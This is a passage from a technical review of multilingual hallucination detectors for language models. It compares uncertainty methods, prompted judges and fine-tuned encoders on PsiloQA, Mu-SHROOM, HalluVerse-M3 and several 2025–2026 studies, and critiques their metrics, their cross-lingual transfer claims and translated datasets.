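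Rykov and colleagues tested three kinds of detector on PsiloQA. The uncertainty methods flag words that the generator gave a low probability. The best of them, Focus, adjusts each token's score for the uncertainty of the earlier tokens that the generator attended to. There were two prompted detectors. Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters, was given three examples in its prompt, while FActScore splits an answer into claims and uses GPT-4o to check each one. To get spans from FActScore, the researchers scored each token by how often it appeared in unsupported claims.

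The third kind consists of small encoders fine-tuned as token classifiers on PsiloQA's training answers from all 14 languages. The researchers used ModernBERT, which was pretrained mainly on English text, and mmBERT, a multilingual model with 307 million parameters.

The table averages the published scores over the 14 languages. Average precision is a ranking score for characters, explained below.

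| Detector | Receives the passage | Average precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | No | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o | Yes | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, three examples | Yes | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| mmBERT, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The fine-tuned encoders perform best, but they had two advantages. They received the passage, which Focus did not, and they were trained on tens of thousands of labels, which the prompted detectors were not. GPT-4o made those labels with the same instructions it followed for the test labels, so the encoders could learn where it tends to start and end a span. Qwen had to infer this from three examples.

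Rykov and colleagues take mmBERT's lead over ModernBERT as evidence that multilingual pretraining matters. It probably does, but mmBERT also has about twice as many parameters, and it leads by 0.03 in average precision even in English. The lead is 0.21 in Farsi and 0.17 in German, which is harder to explain by size alone. ModernBERT still did surprisingly well after fine-tuning, with a slightly higher IoU than mmBERT in Basque and Swedish.

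The uncertainty methods may not have located any spans in some languages. In each of Czech, English, Finnish and Hindi, all three methods tested have identical IoU, although their average precision differs. The researchers chose the thresholds on validation data, and most likely the best threshold made every method mark the whole answer. In that case, marking everything in English gives an IoU of 0.457, which is higher than Qwen's 0.400 and LettuceDetect's 0.433.

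### Finding a span and finding its edges

To calculate average precision, we rank the characters by the detector's score and move down the list. Each time recall rises, we multiply the increase by the precision at that point, then add up the results:

$$\text{AP}=\sum_n p(n)\,\Delta r(n).$$

Suppose the reference marks only "1932" in "Lillian Richter was born in 1932." A detector scores those four characters 0.9, "born in" and the space after it 0.6, and the rest 0.1. The four hallucinated characters have the highest scores, so the average precision is 1. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector marks all 12 characters of "born in 1932", and its IoU is 4/12, or 0.33, because the marked span starts too early.

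Rykov and colleagues conclude from the gap between average precision and IoU that precise boundaries remain a challenge for all methods. However, the two metrics are on different scales. For a single answer with an IoU of $J$, the character-level F1 is

$$F_1=\frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

An IoU of 0.62 corresponds to an F1 of 0.77, which is close to mmBERT's average precision of 0.75. Its gap is therefore weak evidence of poor boundaries. FActScore's IoU of 0.24 corresponds to an F1 of only 0.39, far below its average precision of 0.60. It seems to find the right areas but mark too much or too little. (These conversions are approximate, because the published IoU is an average over many answers.)

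mmBERT's English scores may also be near the limit of what the labels can measure. Its average precision of 0.849 and IoU of 0.707 against GPT-4o's labels are close to GPT-4o's own scores against the human annotators, which were 0.843 and 0.710.

IoU is also risky to compare between languages because the baseline differs. A detector that marks an entire answer has an IoU equal to the hallucinated share of the answer's characters, so this baseline is higher in languages with longer hallucinated spans or shorter answers. mmBERT's IoU is much higher in Finnish (0.68) than in Czech (0.49), but its improvement over the baseline may be the same 0.15 in both. This assumes that the scores shared by the uncertainty methods, 0.53 in Finnish and 0.34 in Czech, come from marking everything.

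The model used to generate answers also varies with language. In ten of PsiloQA's 14 languages, a single model generated all the answers. For example, the Italian answers come from Modello Italia and the Swedish ones from EuroLLM, so a difference between Italian and Swedish scores could reflect differences between the two models. To separate the effect of language from that of the generator, researchers would need answers from the same generators in every language.

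### One model for all languages, or one for each

Rykov and colleagues also trained 14 versions of mmBERT, each on the PsiloQA data for one language, and compared them with the version trained on the whole dataset. They tested all of them on PsiloQA and on Mu-SHROOM, which people labeled. The table shows IoU, with the languages ordered roughly by the number of PsiloQA answers.

| Language | PsiloQA answers | PsiloQA: one language | All | Mu-SHROOM: one language | All |
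|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | nearly 23,000 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Catalan | 5,000–7,000 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 5,000–7,000 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Czech | 5,000–7,000 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Finnish | 5,000–7,000 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Hindi | 5,000–7,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Swedish | 5,000–7,000 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
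| Farsi | 3,700 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Arabic | 2,000–2,500 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Basque | 2,000–2,500 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| French | 2,000–2,500 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Italian | 2,000–2,500 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spanish | 2,000–2,500 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| German | 1,500 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

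(The count for English is uncertain, since the paper's list of generators adds up to only about 11,700 English answers. English still has the most.)

The multilingual model does better in 13 languages on PsiloQA and in 12 on Mu-SHROOM. It averages 0.57 on Mu-SHROOM, slightly higher than Hong and colleagues' competition entry, although it was trained only on GPT-4o's labels. So it learned more than just how GPT-4o marks spans. The comparison isn't exact, because mmBERT normally takes a source passage as input and the paper doesn't specify what it received for Mu-SHROOM's questions.

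Mu-SHROOM also differs fairly little from PsiloQA. Rykov and colleagues took PsiloQA's generators from Mu-SHROOM, and both datasets ask short factual questions about Wikipedia topics in the same languages. The main difference is that humans, rather than GPT-4o, labelled Mu-SHROOM.

They interpret the multilingual model's lead as cross-lingual transfer. The lead does show that examples in other languages help, but the multilingual model also had far more data, and its gains are mostly larger in languages where the single-language model had less. On PsiloQA, IoU rises by 0.15 in German, by an average of 0.09 in the five languages with 2,000 to 2,500 answers, and by 0.07 in the six with 5,000 to 7,000. In English it falls by 0.01. The corresponding changes on Mu-SHROOM are 0.26, 0.12, 0.08 and −0.01.

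We would expect this result if the German detector just needed more examples and examples in other languages worked well enough. The experiment can't show whether the variety of languages helps, because the same number of extra examples in English alone might have helped German just as much.

A controlled test would train one detector on, say, 10,000 English answers and another on 10,000 answers in a mixture of languages, then test both on a language that neither had seen. The actual multilingual model trained on all fourteen languages it was tested on, so its scores are little evidence of how it would perform on a fifteenth.

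The variety of generators is a third possible explanation. The German-only detector was trained on one model's mistakes, while the multilingual detector was trained on mistakes from 24 models. That may be why the average gain is larger on Mu-SHROOM, which includes answers from 38 models.

Finnish is the clearest exception. With multilingual training, its IoU on Mu-SHROOM fell from 0.62 to 0.52, while its average precision fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. The ranking was nearly as good as before, so the threshold or the span boundaries probably changed. Mu-SHROOM has only 100 to 150 test answers per language, so small differences could be due to chance, but a drop of 0.10 probably isn't.

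### Training on PsiloQA or on RAGTruth

In another experiment, using only English data, Rykov and colleagues trained mmBERT on RAGTruth's question-answering part, PsiloQA's English part or both. They tested each version on three benchmarks: Mu-SHROOM's English answers, HalluEntity (157 ChatGPT-written biographies) and FAVA-Bench (902 model-written responses from various tasks).

| Test set | RAGTruth: average precision | IoU | PsiloQA: average precision | IoU | Both: average precision | IoU |
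|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM, English | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| HalluEntity | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| FAVA-Bench | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

PsiloQA's large lead over RAGTruth on Mu-SHROOM could come from its larger size, as the researchers suggest. The RAGTruth portion has only 5,034 training answers. But PsiloQA also resembles Mu-SHROOM more closely. It uses the same generators and type of question, while RAGTruth has longer answers that models wrote from retrieved passages.

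Adding RAGTruth to PsiloQA increased the amount of training data but lowered the IoU on Mu-SHROOM from 0.59 to 0.56. The amount of data therefore isn't all that matters, and the resemblance between training and test data probably explains part of the lead. None of the three versions did well on FAVA-Bench.

### HalluVerse-M3: naming the type of error

Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA use different questions in each language, so some languages may have easier questions. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Halluverse-M3* by translating the same English material into Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. They used summaries of everyday dialogues and answers from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. Native speakers removed bad translations.

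A language model then edited each text to add one of three types of error. An entity error replaces a name with a wrong one, a relation error changes how things are related (such as their order in time), and a sentence error adds a claim that isn't in the original. Two native speakers per language checked the results without seeing which type of error was intended. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.83 in English to 0.74 in Hindi.

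The task is quite different from ordinary detection. A model sees the original text and the edited one, and has to name the type of error. It already knows that there is an error and has the correct version to compare it with, so it only needs to find the difference and classify it. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. These are the accuracies for the best model, the worst model and the average of all 14:

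| Model and task | English | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 89% | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 80% | 76% | 75% | 72% |
| Average, answers | 79% | 75% | 75% | 71% |
| Average, summaries | 70% | 66% | 65% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B, answers | 66% | 62% | 60% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B, summaries | 56% | 51% | 50% | 47% |

Scores are about 8 to 9 points lower on average in Hindi than in English, and 9 to 10 points lower on summaries than on answers. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have an unfair advantage because it also injected the errors.

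The type of error matters more than either. On English answers, GPT-4o correctly classified 96% of entity errors, 87% of relation errors and 74% of sentence errors. On Hindi summaries, the figures were 82%, 71% and 60%. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that subtle, sentence-level hallucinations are hard to detect. But a model could detect an invented sentence and still label it a relation error. That would count as a failure in this test but a success in Mu-SHROOM.

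Translation doesn't make the languages fully comparable. The injected errors often made Hindi and Turkish sentences ungrammatical, especially when the model tried to change a relation. The researchers discarded those examples, so the remaining Hindi and Turkish examples are a different selection from the English ones.

The gaps between languages are also surprisingly regular. On answers, the drop from English to Arabic is 3.5 to 4.0 points for all 14 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o. Even with 1,000 questions per language, chance would normally make these drops vary by a point or more, so the order of the languages is more believable than the exact size of the gaps.

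## Training a detector in English and using it in other languages

Most labelled hallucinations are in English, so the easiest way to get a detector for Hindi or Urdu would be to train one in English and hope that it transfers. PsiloQA can't show whether this works, because its multilingual detector was trained on all 14 languages in its test. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer more directly, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

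### Five languages, four models and three detectors

The study has five question-answering tasks. Three ask for a short fact about a place (its capital, the country it is in, or its official language). Each of these has about 2,400 to 2,500 questions, which GPT-4o-mini translated from English. The other two each have about 2,500 multiple-choice questions, on science and the humanities, in every language except Urdu. Two Mistral models (7 and 24 billion parameters) and two Llama models (8 and 70 billion) answered without any source text, so the study tests factuality rather than grounding.

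The main detector is a probe on the generator's final layer at the first token of the answer, trained on either the attention block's output or the feedforward activations. The other two detectors need no training. SelfCheckGPT compares the wording of the answer with 20 new answers, and semantic entropy groups the new answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

The table shows the published scores averaged over the three short-fact tasks and the models. The probe is the attention version. All rows except the first show AUROC.

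| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' own accuracy | 79% | 63% | 36% | 29% | 30% |
| Probe trained in the same language | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Probe trained in English only | – | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Probe trained on all five languages | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
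| SelfCheckGPT | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

These are the same figures for the multiple-choice tasks:

| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' own accuracy | 64% | 55% | 44% | 42% |
| Probe trained in the same language | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained in English only | – | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on all languages | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

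### Does detection fall as much as accuracy?

Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors suffer much less than the models do. To measure this, they divide the change in accuracy by the change in AUROC and take the logarithm:

$$\text{TPHR}(L)=\log_{10}\frac{|\text{Accuracy}(\text{EN})-\text{Accuracy}(L)|}{|\text{AUROC}(\text{EN})-\text{AUROC}(L)|}.$$

A value above 1 means that accuracy changed more than ten times as much as AUROC. But the ratio is very unstable when the AUROC barely changes. On the country questions, Llama 8B's accuracy is 46 points lower in Bengali than in English, while the AUROC of its feedforward probe is one point higher, so the ratio is 46. Retraining the probe on another random split typically moves its AUROC by about two points, which could cut the ratio to 15 or make it undefined. Because the ratio uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether detection got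 better or worse.

A fairer comparison subtracts the score that guessing would achieve. On short facts in Bengali, the models lose 63% of their English accuracy, while the probe trained in Bengali loses only about 12% of its advantage over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5), which supports the study's conclusion. But on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets 25% right, the models lose 57% of their advantage over guessing and the probe loses 51%, so detection falls almost as much as accuracy.

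Lucky guesses could explain much of that second fall. Suppose a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random. An accuracy of 42% then means that it knows 22% of the answers and guesses another 19% correctly, so nearly half of its correct answers are luck. Nothing inside the model distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If a share $s$ of the correct answers are lucky, a probe that perfectly recognised knowledge would have an AUROC of

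$$1-\frac{s}{2},$$

which is 0.77 in Bengali and 0.90 in English. This difference is about as large as the probe's actual fall. Mistral 7B is the extreme case. It answered only 23% to 26% of the Bengali questions correctly, and its probe had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.52, but no probe could have done much better.

In the short-fact tasks, an answer counts as correct only if it contains the reference answer letter for letter, but Hindi, Bengali and Urdu often allow several spellings of a foreign name. The researchers checked this rule on 50 of Llama 70B's answers for each task and language. On capitals in Urdu, the rule was right 80% of the time, and most of its mistakes outside English were correct answers marked wrong. In English it was right 90% of the time, and its mistakes were usually wrong answers marked correct.

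These labelling mistakes exaggerate the gap between the languages. Llama 70B's measured accuracy on capitals is 86% in English and 31% in Urdu. If every English mistake accepted a wrong answer and every Urdu mistake rejected a right one, as was typical, its true accuracy would be about 76% and 51%, and the gap would shrink from 55 points to 25. This estimate is rough because the samples are small, but the models' decline is probably smaller than it looks. Random labelling errors lower the probe's AUROC, but the probe could also learn which spellings the labelling rule rejects, which would raise its AUROC without making it better at finding false answers.

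Datta and colleagues suggest that detection holds up because choosing between two labels is easier than choosing the next token from a large vocabulary. They found that in low-resource languages, the generators' first-token probabilities were much more spread out than in English, while the probes' outputs were about as concentrated. But concentrated outputs show only that a probe is confident, and it can still be wrong.

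### What happens with English-only training

On short facts, a probe trained in English loses most of its ability to detect hallucinations in the other languages. Its AUROC is 0.64 in German and between 0.54 and 0.59 in the rest, which is lower than semantic entropy achieves without any labels. SelfCheckGPT also does better than the probe in every language, though its scores seem unstable. For Mistral 7B on English questions about capital cities, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was 0.71 with 20 new answers but averaged only 0.58 over runs with 10, 15 and 20.

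Training on all the languages together restores the probe's score to within about 0.02 of same-language training but doesn't improve on it, even though the pooled training set is up to five times as large. The extra examples are mostly translations of the same questions, so they may add little. Users still need labelled examples in the target language, because examples in other languages don't replace them.

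Datta and colleagues explain the poor transfer with an invented example in which a probe reads a single number. In English, hallucinated answers are distributed around −5 and correct ones around 5, both with a variance of 1. In Urdu, hallucinated answers are around 10 and correct ones around −10. Hallucinated and correct answers are almost perfectly separable within each language, but the rule learned in English, that answers above 0 are correct, misclassifies nearly every Urdu answer, so each language needs its own classifier.

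The example shows that good detection within each language doesn't guarantee transfer, but its reversed signal would give an AUROC near 0, whereas the English-trained probes mostly score a little above 0.5. This suggests that much of what they learned in English is irrelevant in the other languages. A uniform shift of the activations wouldn't explain the low AUROCs, at least for a linear probe, because it wouldn't change the order of the scores.

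The position that the probe reads may be a large part of the problem. The final layer prepares the next token, so its state at the start of an answer depends heavily on which word the model is writing. Three patterns in the published results fit this explanation:

- On multiple-choice questions, the answer starts with A, B, C or D in every language, and English-only training costs only 0.02 to 0.06 compared with same-language training. On short facts, where the first word changes with the language, it costs 0.18 to 0.24.
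- German usually spells the names of cities as English does, but often not those of countries or languages. The cost in German is 0.11 for capitals, 0.26 for countries and 0.19 for official languages.
- When the researchers averaged the attention outputs over up to ten answer tokens, English-only training worked better for three of the four languages. Across the three smaller models, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.71 in German, from 0.56 to 0.64 in Hindi and from 0.53 to 0.62 in Urdu. In Bengali it fell from 0.58 to 0.56.

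None of this is conclusive, because the tasks also differ in other ways. The experiments used the final layer because earlier work had found no benefit from other layers, but a layer that offers no benefit within one language could still transfer better to another. Repeating the English-only test with a middle layer would check this with little extra work.

### Adjusting the features for each language

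Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) got more encouraging results between English and Arabic in *CrossHallu*. They used 772 TruthfulQA questions, with Arabic translations that they had checked by hand. Six models answered without a source, and GPT-4o labelled the answers. Their probe uses the probabilities of the answer tokens and measures of how much the hidden states and attention patterns change from layer to layer, rather than reading the hidden states directly.

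These features have different ranges in the two languages. For instance, the models give Arabic tokens lower and more variable probabilities, which Alansari and colleagues attribute to Arabic's complex word forms. They therefore rescale each feature separately in each language so that its values follow a standard normal distribution. This requires a batch of answers in the new language, but no labels for them.

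Transfer lowered performance for every model, though the researchers conclude that the signals carry over for most of them. Two multilingual models, Phi-4-mini and Aya, transferred better than the Arabic-focused ALLaM and SILMA. With only 193 test answers, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the order of the models is uncertain.

The rescaling can correct a shift or a change of scale, but not a reversed signal like the one in the Urdu example. It also discards information about how common hallucinations are. With a single feature and a fixed threshold, the detector would flag the same share of answers in both languages, even if one language had three times as many hallucinations. This doesn't affect AUROC, but it would make the detector useless for comparing hallucination rates between languages.

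### Near-perfect scores on translated benchmarks

Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, report much higher scores. Their detector passes a question and an answer through a frozen language model and summarises the hidden states at up to 32 layers with statistics such as their size and spread. A small transformer network processes these summaries, and several standard classifiers then vote on its output. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate two English datasets into French, Bengali and Amharic. These are the AUROCs with Mistral 7B as the underlying model:

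| Language | HaluEval | Best earlier method | TriviaQA | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984 | 0.954 | 0.983 | 0.851 |
| French | 0.962 | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.813 |
| Bengali | 0.891 | 0.784 | 0.876 | 0.692 |
| Amharic | 0.785 | 0.623 | 0.758 | 0.541 |

The paper describes this as "successfully transferring hallucination detection capabilities" across languages, but it doesn't specify which languages the classifier was trained on. The phrase "without language-specific fine-tuning" might mean only that the underlying language model stayed frozen. The evaluation data combine all four languages, and the researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which fits equally well with training on each language separately or on all of them together. If they trained the classifier on the target language, the results should be compared with the same-language or pooled rows of the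 five-language study, where an AUROC well above chance is normal.

If the languages were pooled for training, the classifier could have been trained on a test question in another language unless all four versions of the question stayed in the same fold.

The datasets also make detection easier than it would be in practice. In the TriviaQA data, every correct answer is the dataset's reference answer, and Gemma 2 2B wrote every wrong one. HaluEval's question-answering data have a similar split. A detector can therefore learn to tell reference answers from model-written ones by clues such as length, which translation preserves.

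Alvi and colleagues attribute the low Amharic scores to the underlying models' poor knowledge of facts in that language. Worse translations may also contribute. Native speakers checked a sample of the Bengali translations, but the researchers checked the French and Amharic samples by translating them back into English and comparing them with the originals. Clumsy Amharic could pass this check if the translator can still convert its own output back into accurate English.

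### Using detectors to compare languages

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* avoids the transfer problem by making training data in each target language. It uses LettuceDetect's software to inject errors into answers about Wikipedia text in 306 languages and trains token classifiers for 30 European ones. The classifiers perform a grounded task, looking for content that departs from the supplied text.

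The benchmark then uses these classifiers to estimate how often five language models hallucinate in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. The estimated rates are consistently higher in lower-resource languages, especially Icelandic, where up to 60% of the answers from the smallest model (Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters) contain at least one flagged error.

A higher reported rate can mean that the model hallucinates more or that the detector works less well. In this hypothetical example, a model hallucinates in 20% of its answers in both languages:

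| Per 1,000 answers | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hallucination | 200 | 200 |
| Detector's recall | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Detector's false-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Hallucinations it flags | 180 | 160 |
| Faithful answers it flags | 40 | 160 |
| Reported hallucination rate | 22% | 32% |

The detector reports a gap of 10 points where none exists. In general, if the true rate is $\pi$, the detector's recall $r$ and its false-alarm rate $f$, the reported rate is $q=\pi r+(1-\pi)f$. Someone who knows $r$ and $f$ in each language can reverse this:

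$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

For language B, the result is (0.32 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.2, the true rate.

To estimate $r$ and $f$, people who read each language would have to label a sample of natural answers. Scores on held-out injected errors aren't enough, because recall may be lower on natural errors. The sample should include answers from every model in the comparison. A very small model may write clumsy Icelandic, and a classifier that has only seen fluent text might flag the clumsy parts even when they are faithful.

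The correction also magnifies errors in its inputs. Suppose people label 125 random answers in language B and find 25 with a hallucination. Estimating $r$ and $f$ from these labels and applying the formula would give a true rate of 20% with a standard error of about 6 points. Counting the hallucinated answers gives the same 20% with a standard error of 3.6 points, so with a detector this weak, the human labels alone give a more precise estimate than the formula.

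Comparing two models in the same language is safer. If the detector has the same recall and false-alarm rate on both models, and its recall exceeds its false-alarm rate, the model with the higher reported hallucination rate does hallucinate more. The size of the difference would still need correcting.

### Translating the training data

Another remedy is to translate a dataset that humans have already labelled. For *Turk-LettuceDetect*, Taş, El Huseyni and colleagues (2025) had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model translate RAGTruth into Turkish. They put tags around the hallucinated spans and told the model to translate the text inside them without adding or removing tags. They then trained three encoders as token classifiers on the translated data, as in LettuceDetect.

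Translating the corpus into one language took only about 12 hours on a single data-centre GPU, and training each detector took another two. LettuceDetect has versions for German, French, Spanish, Italian, Polish and Chinese.

The best Turkish detector, which uses a base-size ModernBERT, has an F1 of 0.727. The smaller version of English LettuceDetect, which is the closer match in size, has a response-level F1 of 0.761. If the Turkish figure is also measured on whole responses, the drop from English to Turkish is about 0.03. Taş and colleagues cite 0.792 for English, which would make the drop about 0.07, but that score belongs to LettuceDetect's larger version.

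The test set is also a translation, and its errors are ones that six models made in English in 2023, so this comparison doesn't show how well the detector would work on responses that a model wrote in Turkish. The test set keeps RAGTruth's weaknesses too, including its unmarked errors and the shortcut that detectors can take by recognising the task.

Translation can also introduce new labelling errors. The researchers used separate instructions to translate the prompts, which contain the sources, and the responses, so the same name could be translated differently in each. Datta and colleagues found that some translation systems turned the company name "Future Shop" into the Hindi for "shop of the future". If this happened in a response but not in its source, a supported claim would look invented.

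Span boundaries may also shift between languages. "In Ankara" is "Ankara'da" in Turkish, and "from Ankara" is "Ankara'dan". If only the preposition is wrong in English, the Turkish label has to cover either the suffix or the whole word, including the correct name. This affects span scores more than response-level verdicts.

It would also help to know whether translating the training data was necessary. EuroBERT, one of the three encoders, is multilingual, so researchers could train it on the English RAGTruth and test it on the Turkish version. Comparing that score with its score after Turkish training would show how much the translation helped. The weak English-only results in the five-language study don't settle this, because they come from probes on a generator's activations in a task with no source text. A multilingual encoder that compares a response with a source text might transfer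 much better.

### Translating the input, and mixed-language evidence

A user could instead translate each source and response into English and run an English detector. This needs no new training, but translating long sources takes a lot of computation. Translation mistakes would also accumulate over a long response. Some would cause false alarms, and others could hide a real error by replacing an unusual wrong detail with the expected one.

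The fair way to measure this loss would be to translate RAGTruth into Turkish and back, then run the English detector on it. The labels for whole responses would stay the same, so any drop from the original score would come from translation. The result would probably overstate the loss slightly, because the text would have been translated twice instead of once.

In many real systems, the source and response are in different languages. A company might keep its manuals in English and answer customers in Turkish. The detector then has to recognise that a Turkish sentence means the same as an English one, even when names and units are written differently. The five-language study, *CrossHallu* and *MULTIHALUDET* give their detectors no source, and Taş and colleagues translated both the source and the response, so none of these four studies tests this case.

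The Turkish corpus would make it easy to test detectors when the source and response are in different languages. Each source and response exists in both English and Turkish, so they can be paired in four ways with the same human labels. If a detector did well on the all-English and all-Turkish pairs but poorly on the two mixed pairs, its difficulty would be in matching meaning across languages rather than in reading Turkish.
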